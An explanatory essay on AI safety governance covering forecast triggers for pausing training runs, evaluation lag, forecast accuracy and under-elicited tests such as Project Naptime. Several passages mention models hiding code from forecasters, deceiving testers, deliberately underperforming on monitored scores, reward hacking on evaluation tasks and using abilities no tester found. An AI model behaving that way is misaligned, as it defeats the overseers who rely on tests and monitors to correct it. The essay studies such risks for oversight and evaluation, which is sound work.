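Pimpale and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 random samples from their data, repeated the forecast for each one, and measured the spread of the results. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, their best guess was that AI would match the human experts' score around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

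Even an interval of nearly eight years does not account for the chance that the historical trend will break. Bootstrapping measures how much the estimate depends on which models happen to be in the data, and every sample comes from that same trend. The forecaster has to widen the range by judgement to allow for a break.

Finally, the developer compares the forecast with the threshold. Suppose it has judged that a model becomes dangerous at about 75 percent. The central forecast of 71 percent is below this, but the range from 59 to 80 percent includes it. The run could start under a rule that uses the central forecast, but not under one that uses the top of the range. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand what probability of crossing the threshold it will accept, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

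### OpenAI's forecast clause

The clearest forecast trigger in a developer's policy is in the framework that OpenAI published in December 2023. It rated each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. Three of its rules applied if OpenAI's models "reach (or are forecasted to reach)" a given level before safeguards:

- At a forecast of high risk, OpenAI would strengthen its security against theft of the model.
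- At a forecast of high risk, it would not deploy the model until safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to medium.
- At a forecast of critical risk, it would ensure that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to high or below, and would continue to increase the model's capabilities only if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe.

OpenAI's reason was that safeguards such as stronger security take time to put in place. To plan for this, the company wanted a "preparedness roadmap" based on research into how dangerous capabilities grow with scale.

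The rules are less strict than they first appear, because each required the safeguards to be ready "by the time" the model reached the level in question. A forecast therefore set a deadline, and OpenAI could have continued training while working to meet it.

OpenAI went further in an example of how the framework might operate. Its Preparedness team, which studied these risks, discovers a much more effective way of prompting models. The team uses it to update its scaling estimates and projects that cybersecurity risk will become critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. It asks for an urgent review, and an internal advisory group and the chief executive accept the evidence. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has safeguards that would keep the remaining risk at high or below, and strengthens its security against anyone who might now want to steal the model.

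Ending the pause depends on tests. The team evaluates the model every month, with and without safeguards, and concludes that the safeguards are sufficient. If OpenAI can find a qualified outside auditor, the auditor confirms this conclusion before the company resumes the development that would take the model to the critical level.

OpenAI did not specify how probable a critical result had to be, how wide an error range it would accept, or which forecasting method the team should use. A forecast would have stopped a run only if the company's leaders found it convincing. They had also adopted the framework on the understanding that a pause would be a last resort.

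The 2025 revision relied less on forecasts, at least as summarised in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In that summary, the safeguard requirement applies to systems that "reach" the High or Critical level.

A real case similar to the example occurred in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days, and it mentioned no earlier forecast of the result. OpenAI was still strengthening its security when it already had the model, whereas in the 2023 example it would have had up to six months to prepare.

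### Forecasts by AI systems with inside access

OpenAI left both the forecast and the decision to the company doing the training. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposed taking both away from the company. A government agency or its contractor would run a group of AI forecasters built on several frontier models. The forecasters would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each forecaster would independently estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developers continued with their current plans.

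Abaluck argued against waiting for test results because a demonstrated capability may be a poor guide to danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in an ability nobody was measuring. He wanted AI forecasters because they can update their estimates continually and consider many more events than a prediction market, which needs enough traders for every question.

#### What a forecast must specify

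Abaluck wanted each forecast to be as precise as a prediction market contract, so that people could later agree on whether the event had happened. He listed five components and illustrated them with a hypothetical OpenAI model.

| Component | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and its severity | An AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least 1 million people |
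| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place and population | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially to it |

In the hacking example, the developer predicts a score and then has to work out what dangerous capability it implies. Abaluck's forecasters would instead estimate the probability of the harm itself, so they would also have to consider who might misuse the model and how well society would defend itself.

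#### Pausing and resuming

If the forecast probability of disaster rose above a set limit, the developers would have to pause further work on frontier models during a thorough audit. The forecasters would keep estimating the probability of disaster if work resumed, and the pause would end once that estimate had stayed low enough for a fixed period. The largest developers would also need official permission for any training run or deployment above a given level of forecast risk, so the proposal could stop a run before it started.

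Abaluck did not propose a numerical limit and left the question for separate study. He thought a 10 percent risk of human extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action, but that even a modest risk might justify a shutdown. An official using the proposal would also need a rule for combining several risks into one figure, perhaps by taking the highest.

#### What remains unproven

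Abaluck listed questions that researchers must answer before anyone relies on such forecasts. One is whether AI forecasters with inside information can beat public forecasts of ordinary events, such as the release dates of new models or their scores on future benchmarks. Another is whether AI can predict developments closer to the dangers, such as biosecurity failures that fall short of disaster. In one of his examples, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled person. Researchers could check whether forecasters can predict the speedups that later models will achieve on larger networks. For both questions, they would compare the AI forecasters with prediction markets and with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally good at predicting world events.

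Estimates of how well AI systems already forecast differ. On ForecastBench, a public test, Abaluck found that the best language models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rates several specialised AI systems higher. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used a different measure, on which the best AI systems would score about 31 in July 2026 and the top human professionals 36. It predicted that the two would be level in about six months.

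Success on everyday questions would not show that AI can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because a forecaster could underestimate the probability of every disaster tenfold and still score almost perfectly. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability of a disaster is 1 percent and a forecaster puts it at 0.1 percent, its expected score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. Abaluck measured a gap of about 0.015 between two ordinary language models, which is nearly 200 times larger.

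Abaluck proposed testing the forecasters on more frequent events for this reason. But if the forecast for GPT-7 is high enough to stop its release, the condition in the table never occurs, and nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Developers and regulators could check only the forecasts that had allowed work to continue.

The wording of the condition can also make a forecast misleading. OpenAI would be more likely to release GPT-7 without biosecurity safeguards if its own tests had shown the model to be harmless. An accurate forecast of the risk if OpenAI releases it this way could therefore be low, even though forcing the company to drop its safeguards would be very dangerous. Abaluck acknowledged that regulators need to know how much each possible measure would change the risk. But he thought such forecasts would depend too heavily on each measure's details, and that conditional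 forecasts could at least indicate when some action was needed.

Developers, or the models they are training, might hide information from the forecasters. Abaluck proposed audits and severe penalties for companies that did so. He did not think regulators could entirely prevent models from concealing code, and suggested that the forecasters allow for this in their estimates.

### Disclosing expected capabilities

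A more modest proposal is that developers tell others what they expect before a training run begins. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), said that frontier developers would probably need stricter standards, including risk assessments before training and a rule against large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next. It described both practices as being at an early stage.

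Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, listed what a developer could disclose, including the planned dates of the run, the compute it would use, a description of the training data, the model's expected capability, and whether the model would approach any risk threshold. The developer would also name its testers and state how much time they would have. Some of this would be public, and the more sensitive details would go only to trusted bodies such as the developer's home government.

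Haydn Belfield saw practical uses for this information even if it did not stop any runs. A government testing institute could have staff available when training ended, which would shorten evaluation lag. Officials could also check the disclosures against each other, because scaling laws imply that the expected capability should roughly match the run's length, compute and amount of data. If a company announced its largest run ever but predicted hardly any improvement, officials would have reason to ask why.

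Companies might object that disclosure is a burden and would help their competitors, since release dates and compute reveal much about a company's plans and costs. Belfield replied that writing the documents would cost very little compared with the training run, and that companies should already have capability predictions because they need them to keep their other safety commitments. He took the objection about competitors more seriously, and wanted companies and governments to weigh it separately for each item disclosed.

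Disclosure would also let outsiders calculate the usual size and direction of forecasting errors, if every developer published its expectations before training and its test results afterwards. Without such a record, most of the evidence on forecast accuracy comes from people outside the companies.

### How accurate forecasts have been

#### Loss

Forecasters have done best at predicting loss. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any of its results, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss.

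Extrapolating that far was impressive, but a developer cannot tell from a model's loss whether it has a dangerous ability. OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on most of a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute, and these predictions were mostly accurate. But the same report describes a reasoning task on which earlier models had done worse as they grew larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so anyone who had extrapolated from the earlier models would have predicted the wrong direction.

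#### Benchmark scores

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts for January 2026, which can now be checked. Besides RE-Bench, they covered SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) and Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions). They gave separate forecasts for models with weak and strong elicitation, except on RE-Bench, where they had data only for weak elicitation. The results at the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which also reports the median forecast of 421 survey respondents.

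| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, weak elicitation | Pimpale and colleagues, strong elicitation | Survey median | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high with strong elicitation, within the method's normal error. The forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low, even with strong elicitation. AI scores on RE-Bench passed the human experts' score about a year before the forecast date. That was still within the forecast's very wide interval, and the result covers only five of the seven tasks.

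Of the three benchmarks, Cybench comes closest to measuring a dangerous capability, and it had the larger error of the two that had a strong-elicitation forecast. Epoch AI suggested that survey respondents erred partly because they guessed how hard the tasks were instead of extrapolating the trend. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate the trend, and their forecast was only 4 points higher.

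Todd reviewed a wider range of forecasts over 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too low, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Two of Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would reach 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it scored 53 percent a year early.

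The survey's forecast looks much better than this. Respondents predicted a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. But they were an unusual group, mostly early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A trigger based on forecasts could therefore give very different results depending on whom the developer asked.

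A small error in forecasting a score can also mean a large error in forecasting when a model will reach it. Suppose the best score on a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a new model scores 5 points above the trend. It has reached that score four months early. That error may not matter to an investor, but it would use up most of the six months' warning in OpenAI's example.

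#### Dangerous thresholds

Forecasts that a model will cross a danger threshold are much rarer. Respondents to the same survey estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. The median estimates were 60 percent for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65 percent for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30 percent for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended.

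The three median forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Three related questions are far too few to measure forecasting skill, but the largest error was on the weapons question, the only one about the high level, at which OpenAI required stronger safeguards. According to Epoch AI, many respondents had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

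OpenAI has also warned about its own models, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) describes. In June 2025 the company warned that upcoming models might reach its High level in biology, and in July it released one that it rated High. In December it announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its best model's score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 to 76 percent in the previous few months. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity.

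Both warnings came true, but OpenAI gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell how confident it was. The biology warning came only a month before the release. OpenAI also decides its own ratings, so forecasting them partly means forecasting how cautious the company will be.

Mathematics provides a cleaner test of whether people can predict a new kind of ability from benchmark scores, since a proof is either correct or not. According to Todd, the median estimate in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reported that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. His own estimate had been a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He had expected FrontierMath scores to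 rise more slowly, and had also thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. A developer could make the same kind of error as the second when inferring a dangerous capability from a benchmark score, and in Todd's case it made the forecast too low.

### Stopping a run on a forecast

This record supports a strong objection to forecast triggers. Large training runs are very expensive, and a developer that stops one loses money and falls behind its competitors. It may be unreasonable to accept these losses because of a predicted benchmark score that could easily be off by 16 points, when nobody knows how the benchmark relates to real danger. A test result can also be wrong, but it is a measurement of an existing model.

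OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how disruptive precautions can be. After the Astra results and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. It reported that bringing its research systems up to the new security standard had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI accepted this disruption in response to test results and a real incident, and would presumably have been more reluctant to accept it in response to a forecast.

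The main reply is that a developer also relies on a prediction when it goes ahead with training. In the hacking example, the forecast range is 59 to 80 percent and the danger begins at about 75. A developer that starts the run without safeguards is acting as though the model will end up below 75. The uncertainty is the same whichever option it chooses, so it does not by itself favour training. Developers also trust forecasts when it suits them, since nobody would pay for an enormous run without expecting a better model.

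Both parts of this reply have limits. A developer can be confident that a larger model will be better in general but have little idea how good it will be at hacking. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier research that found compute predicts average performance across many tasks but not performance on individual ones. Amodei made a similar point in 2023 when he defended frequent testing.

The developer can also start the run, test the model during training, and stop if necessary. It then relies only on the tests to reveal danger in time, which is much safer than relying on a prediction of the final result. This is a good alternative to requiring a forecast for risks from public use. It works less well for theft or for misbehaviour during training, because safeguards against these may take longer to build than the run takes to reach a dangerous checkpoint, in which case only a forecast can give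 enough notice.

When a forecast is too uncertain to use, someone still has to choose a default. Anderljung and colleagues thought regulators should assume that the next generation of the most advanced models could be dangerous enough to need regulation, because nobody could reliably predict which ones would be. OpenAI adopted a similar default for cybersecurity in December 2025. Such a default is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but it can require safeguards for many models that turn out not to need them. Developers will tolerate this more readily when the safeguard is better security than when it is a halt to training.

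A developer can also respond to a worrying forecast by gathering better evidence. While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI carried out smaller ones to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Smaller runs can also improve a capability forecast. In the hacking example, the developer could first train a model with 4 times the effective compute of the last one instead of 16 times. Suppose it scores 54 percent, as the trend implies. The full run would then be only one fourfold step away, and the same uncertainty about the slope would give a forecast of 66 to 76 percent, a range half as wide as before. The smaller run uses a quarter as much compute as the full one. The top of the range is still just above 75 percent, so the developer would have to decide whether to do another intermediate run or prepare the safeguards.

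## The delay between reaching a capability and acting on a test result

Intermediate runs give a developer better evidence, but like all tests, they take time. During the evaluation lag, the developer waits for the next scheduled test, prepares the model, runs the test, interprets the results and decides what to do. If the developer decides to add safeguards that do not exist yet, their lead time adds to the delay.

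### The parts of the delay

The interval rules determine how long a new capability can exist before testing begins. Anthropic's first policy allowed up to three months between tests of an existing model. If users discovered a dangerous new way of prompting the model the day after a round of tests, Anthropic might not test for it until almost three months later. If such discoveries are equally likely at any time, the average wait is about six weeks.

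Testers then have to prepare the model, since refusal training can hide what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice at the large AI companies, recommends keeping a version for testing that rarely refuses, possibly with extra fine-tuning in the dangerous field being tested.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps an outside tester takes. METR first arranges access to the model and learns how it behaves. It then uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. METR then runs the main test, with six attempts at each task and about 1,000 in all.

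Those attempts should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because the software breaks or a task needs repair. Its staff also look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. Several people review the suspicious attempts before METR finalises the scores. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, so faster computers would shorten it only slightly.

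The Frontier Model Forum gives similar figures for the companies' own tests. The table lists them alongside METR's figures and those from a human trial described below.

| Type of test | What testers do | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier model | Run automated benchmarks | Days |
| Tests of skills that an attacker would need | Run automated tests, have experts attempt misuse (red-teaming), review the results | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings are worrying |
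| METR's software tasks | Run an AI agent on each task several times and check for reward hacking | At least 1 to 2 weeks |
| Human trial in a laboratory | Compare novices who have AI help with novices who do not | 8 weeks of sessions; nearly 8 months from the first session to publication |

The decision itself can be quick, as when OpenAI announced its findings about Astra the day after reaching them. Decisions take longer when more people have to agree. Most large developers keep the team that tests a model separate from the team that builds it, and some add reviewers who challenge the testers' methods. These checks protect the testers from commercial pressure, so removing them to save a few days might make the decision less reliable.

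Preparing safeguards can take far longer than testing a model. Anthropic described its stricter safeguards in September 2023 and activated them 20 months later, in May 2025. That is long compared with a two-week test, although it does not measure lead time, because Anthropic was not working on the safeguards at full speed throughout and no model needed them at first. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), if a model needed safeguards that were not ready, the company would use interim measures to keep the risk acceptable until they were.

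Tests can also finish late. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) disclosed that the company completed one set of tests three days late in the policy's first year. Anthropic had used the extra time to improve the tests, and judged that the delay posed minimal risk because its models were still far enough from the thresholds. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking compliance.

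Anthropic also replaced its three-month rule for retesting with the six-month one, and this change matters more than the three days. It doubled the longest wait for a model that was improving only through better prompts and tools, but it gave the testers more time to do each round well.

### Laboratory trials in biology

Human trials take much longer than other tests, and developers now need them more. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that a model's risk is low. Passing them does not prove that the risk is high, either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

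The largest published trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had appeared six days earlier. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

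Hong and colleagues asked participants to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

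On the study's main measure, four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant. More of those with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), although this could also have been chance. They also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

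So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Given the rate they saw among people without AI, they calculated that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

#### The age of the models

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, the models participants had started with, such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, had all been out for nearly eight months or more. Participants also received new models as companies released them, but GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Adding models kept the trial slightly more up to date, but it also made the result an average over several models,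 which cannot show how much the newest ones helped.

The companies may have learned the results before the public did, because the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the eight months don't include the time Hong and colleagues needed to design the trial, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants.

A late result from a slow trial is more useful for confirming that a new model needs safeguards than for showing that it can do without them. If novices had done much better with Claude Opus 4, a developer could reasonably have assumed that they would do at least as well with a stronger successor, and could have applied safeguards to both models. A reassuring result for Opus 4 is much weaker evidence about its successor, which may be able to give help that Opus 4 could not.

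### How much models improve during the delay

METR's time horizon gives a rough way to convert a delay into growth in capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon of the best models grows over a delay of t months by a factor of

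2^(t / 3.6)

The table applies this formula to the delays described so far.

| Delay | Example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Anthropic's late tests | 1.02x |
| 2 weeks | A longer round of company tests | 1.1x |
| 8 weeks | The laboratory sessions of the biology trial | 1.4x |
| 3 months | The longest wait between tests in Anthropic's 2023 policy | 1.8x |
| 6 months | The equivalent wait in its 2024 policy | 3.2x |
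| 8 months | The biology trial from first session to publication | 4.7x |

Measurements from the period of the biology trial suggest a similar figure. METR estimated that GPT-5, the strongest model participants had for more than a few days, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Two days after Hong and colleagues published, METR added an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave this as about 12 hours, roughly five times as long. The estimate was very uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Its 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 29.

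These factors measure task length, not effective compute, so they can't be compared directly with the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. To tell how much of that buffer a 4.7-fold increase in time horizon uses up, a developer would need a separate estimate of how much effective compute it takes to double the time horizon. The factors also come mostly from software tasks, and a model's ability to help a novice in a laboratory may have grown faster or more slowly.

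Multiplying the time horizon by the same amount also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. The statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. The rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, difficulty increased fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Current models have horizons of many hours, so this problem affects the table less than it would have affected a similar table for models from a few years ago.

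The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10 percent, horizons would grow by a factor of between about 4.1 and 5.5 over eight months.

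A larger uncertainty is whether the rate will stay the same, since it has been rising. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023, which implies growth of 3.6 times in eight months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic in November and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones.) A testing process that takes as long as it did two years ago therefore now allows considerably more growth before a decision.

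The growth in the table is mostly from one model to the next. A fully trained model's weights do not change during eight weeks of testing, so the developer's decision about that model can still be correct, but by then the developer may be training a successor that nobody has tested.

### Use before the tests finish and after release

Developers often let some people use a model while testing continues. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may share it with red-teamers and trusted partners or run small experiments with users when early tests indicate minimal risk. They may also limit how much each person can use it. These arrangements add little risk of misuse by amateurs, because hardly any amateurs will have access.

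They give less protection when the danger comes from the model itself or from well-equipped thieves. A model that can act independently might do something unexpected even in a controlled setting, and one that can deceive people might undermine the tests. A developer that lets its staff use such a model before finishing the tests has already accepted part of the risk they are meant to measure. For models that show a large jump in capability, the Forum suggests limiting access to essential teams until monitoring and other safeguards are in place.

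A model can also improve in practice after release, as people find better prompts, build new tools and combine models with different strengths. The Forum notes that this progress is often rapid just after release, and that within months users may be able to do things with the model that they could not do at launch. A developer can therefore treat a test result as valid only for a limited period and set a date for the next test.

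Anthropic's 2024 policy also tried to allow for this in advance. When a model needed comprehensive testing, the company had to judge whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after improvements a moderately resourced group could make. Its testers had to account for the possibility that someone would fine-tune or steal the model in the following months. Anthropic admitted that these future improvements were very difficult to estimate. It required new tests after six months because it could not measure the effect of the improvements more precisely.

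### Shortening the delay

#### Pausing the run

A developer can stop training while it tests a checkpoint, so that the model's training compute doesn't grow before the results arrive. Take the 100-day run described earlier, which ends at 10 times the compute of the last tested model. Under a fourfold rule, the developer tests on day 40. If the tests take two weeks and training continues, the model will have 1.35 times the checkpoint's compute when the results arrive. Under a twofold rule, the first test is due on day 20, and two more weeks of training would bring the model to 1.7 times the checkpoint's compute, because the checkpoint has used less compute by then.

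One two-week pause for testing extends the run from 100 days to 114. A twofold rule requires three rounds of tests, which would extend it to 142 days. During a pause, the developer's computers stand idle unless it has other work for them, and its competitors continue training. A pause also has no effect on growth before the test began, or on the risk that someone steals the checkpoint.

A human trial takes too long for this approach. An eight-week trial that started on day 40 would end on day 96, when the run was almost complete, and pausing the run for the trial would lengthen it by more than half. If the main worry is misuse by customers, the developer can instead finish training and delay the release, which loses sales but doesn't leave the computers idle.

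Testing in stages, as Anthropic proposed in 2023, can avoid most pauses, provided that the quick first test identifies the models that matter.

#### Automated tests and monitoring

Automated tests remove much of the wait for experts, and a developer can prepare them before the model exists. But they are expensive to build, and they become less useful as models improve. METR contracts skilled professionals to attempt its tasks to learn how long each one takes a person. By May 2026 it was warning that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. If a new set of tasks is useful until time horizons have grown fourfold, and they double every 3.6 months, the set will last a little over seven months.

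Testing quickly is also of limited use when the quick tests can no longer show whether a model has reached the capability, which is Anthropic's present difficulty in biology. Automated tests are more convincing for hacking or software development, because the model can attempt the dangerous activity itself, or something close to it, on an isolated computer.

Continuous monitoring mainly shortens the wait for the next scheduled test. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers that follow "leading indicators" throughout training, such as benchmark scores or how well the model predicts scientific text. Some have begun to build real-time dashboards of these figures. If a score departs sharply from the pattern of earlier models, the developer can start thorough tests at once. Developers also have reason to investigate an unexpectedly low score, because the test may be faulty or the model may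 be underperforming deliberately.

Monitoring takes few resources once the system exists, but nobody can yet reliably translate a change in these scores into a change in real-world ability. An alarm set to respond to small changes will often interrupt the developer's work unnecessarily, while one set to respond only to large changes may miss a dangerous skill that grows while the average score hardly changes. After an alarm, the developer still has to run the slower tests.

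#### Tests that cannot be hurried

Developers can save time in a human trial by recruiting participants in advance, preparing the analysis before the results arrive, and sharing the findings with decision-makers before publication. Adding participants would make the result more precise. But none of these steps shortens the laboratory work, because cells take days to grow and the trial is meant to test what novices can learn over many weeks. A shorter trial would probably have been even less informative, since so few people finished in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues suggested that future trials might need to last longer.

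The Forum considers such trials too expensive to run on every model. It suggests running them periodically, partly to learn which scores on shorter tests correspond to success in the laboratory. Developers could then use the shorter tests to judge new models. This would shorten the lag for each model from months to weeks, but it assumes that the relationship between scores and laboratory success stays the same as models improve. That relationship may also be weak already, since the models in the 2025 trial had done very well on biology benchmarks but made little measurable difference to how many people finished.

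A developer can also add safeguards before it knows the test result. The Forum describes companies that put in place protections strong enough for any plausible result, then release the model to a limited group while detailed tests continue. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly treated a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. One drawback is that users may face restrictions that a harmless model did not need. The safeguards must also already exist, so the developer has to start building them before it has the test result.

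## Tests that understate or cannot settle what a model can do

Even a test that finishes on time can understate what a model can do. A model that breaks into a practice computer network has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers learn only that it failed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts they gave it. Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat a test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities. They argue that tests cannot establish an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's best performance.

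Tests may also understate the danger from a model that can pick up missing skills while it works. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails tests of every skill an attack requires could still learn what it lacks from material in the prompt, without further training.

How much a missed ability matters depends on who else could find it. To assess the risk of misuse, testers only need to get more out of the model than attackers can, and they have some advantages, such as access to versions without refusal training. They lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers could probably outdo amateurs but might not match a government's specialists. The problem is worse for a model with harmful aims of its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found.

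### Project Naptime

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which includes tests of whether language models can find and exploit security flaws. No model did very well, and Meta's researchers concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5 percent on tasks involving a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of its allotted memory.

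Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the format made the tasks unrealistically hard. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single input string, without room to reason or a chance to test the input. They ran the same tasks with Project Naptime, a scaffold that let the model browse the code, write Python scripts, watch the program run in a debugger and submit answers for automatic checking. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. GPT-4 Turbo now scored 71 percent with one attempt and 100 percent with ten.

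The table gives average scores, which include partial credit. The figures for the original prompt come from Glazunov and Brand's own runs, so GPT-4 Turbo's score differs slightly from the one Meta reported.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
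| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

Extra attempts with the original prompt helped much less than the new scaffold. They produced only partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected this approach to level off at about 50 percent. Most of the improvement came from the tools and the room to reason, but only for models able to use them. The original prompt also didn't state that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence stating this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 26 to 72 percent.

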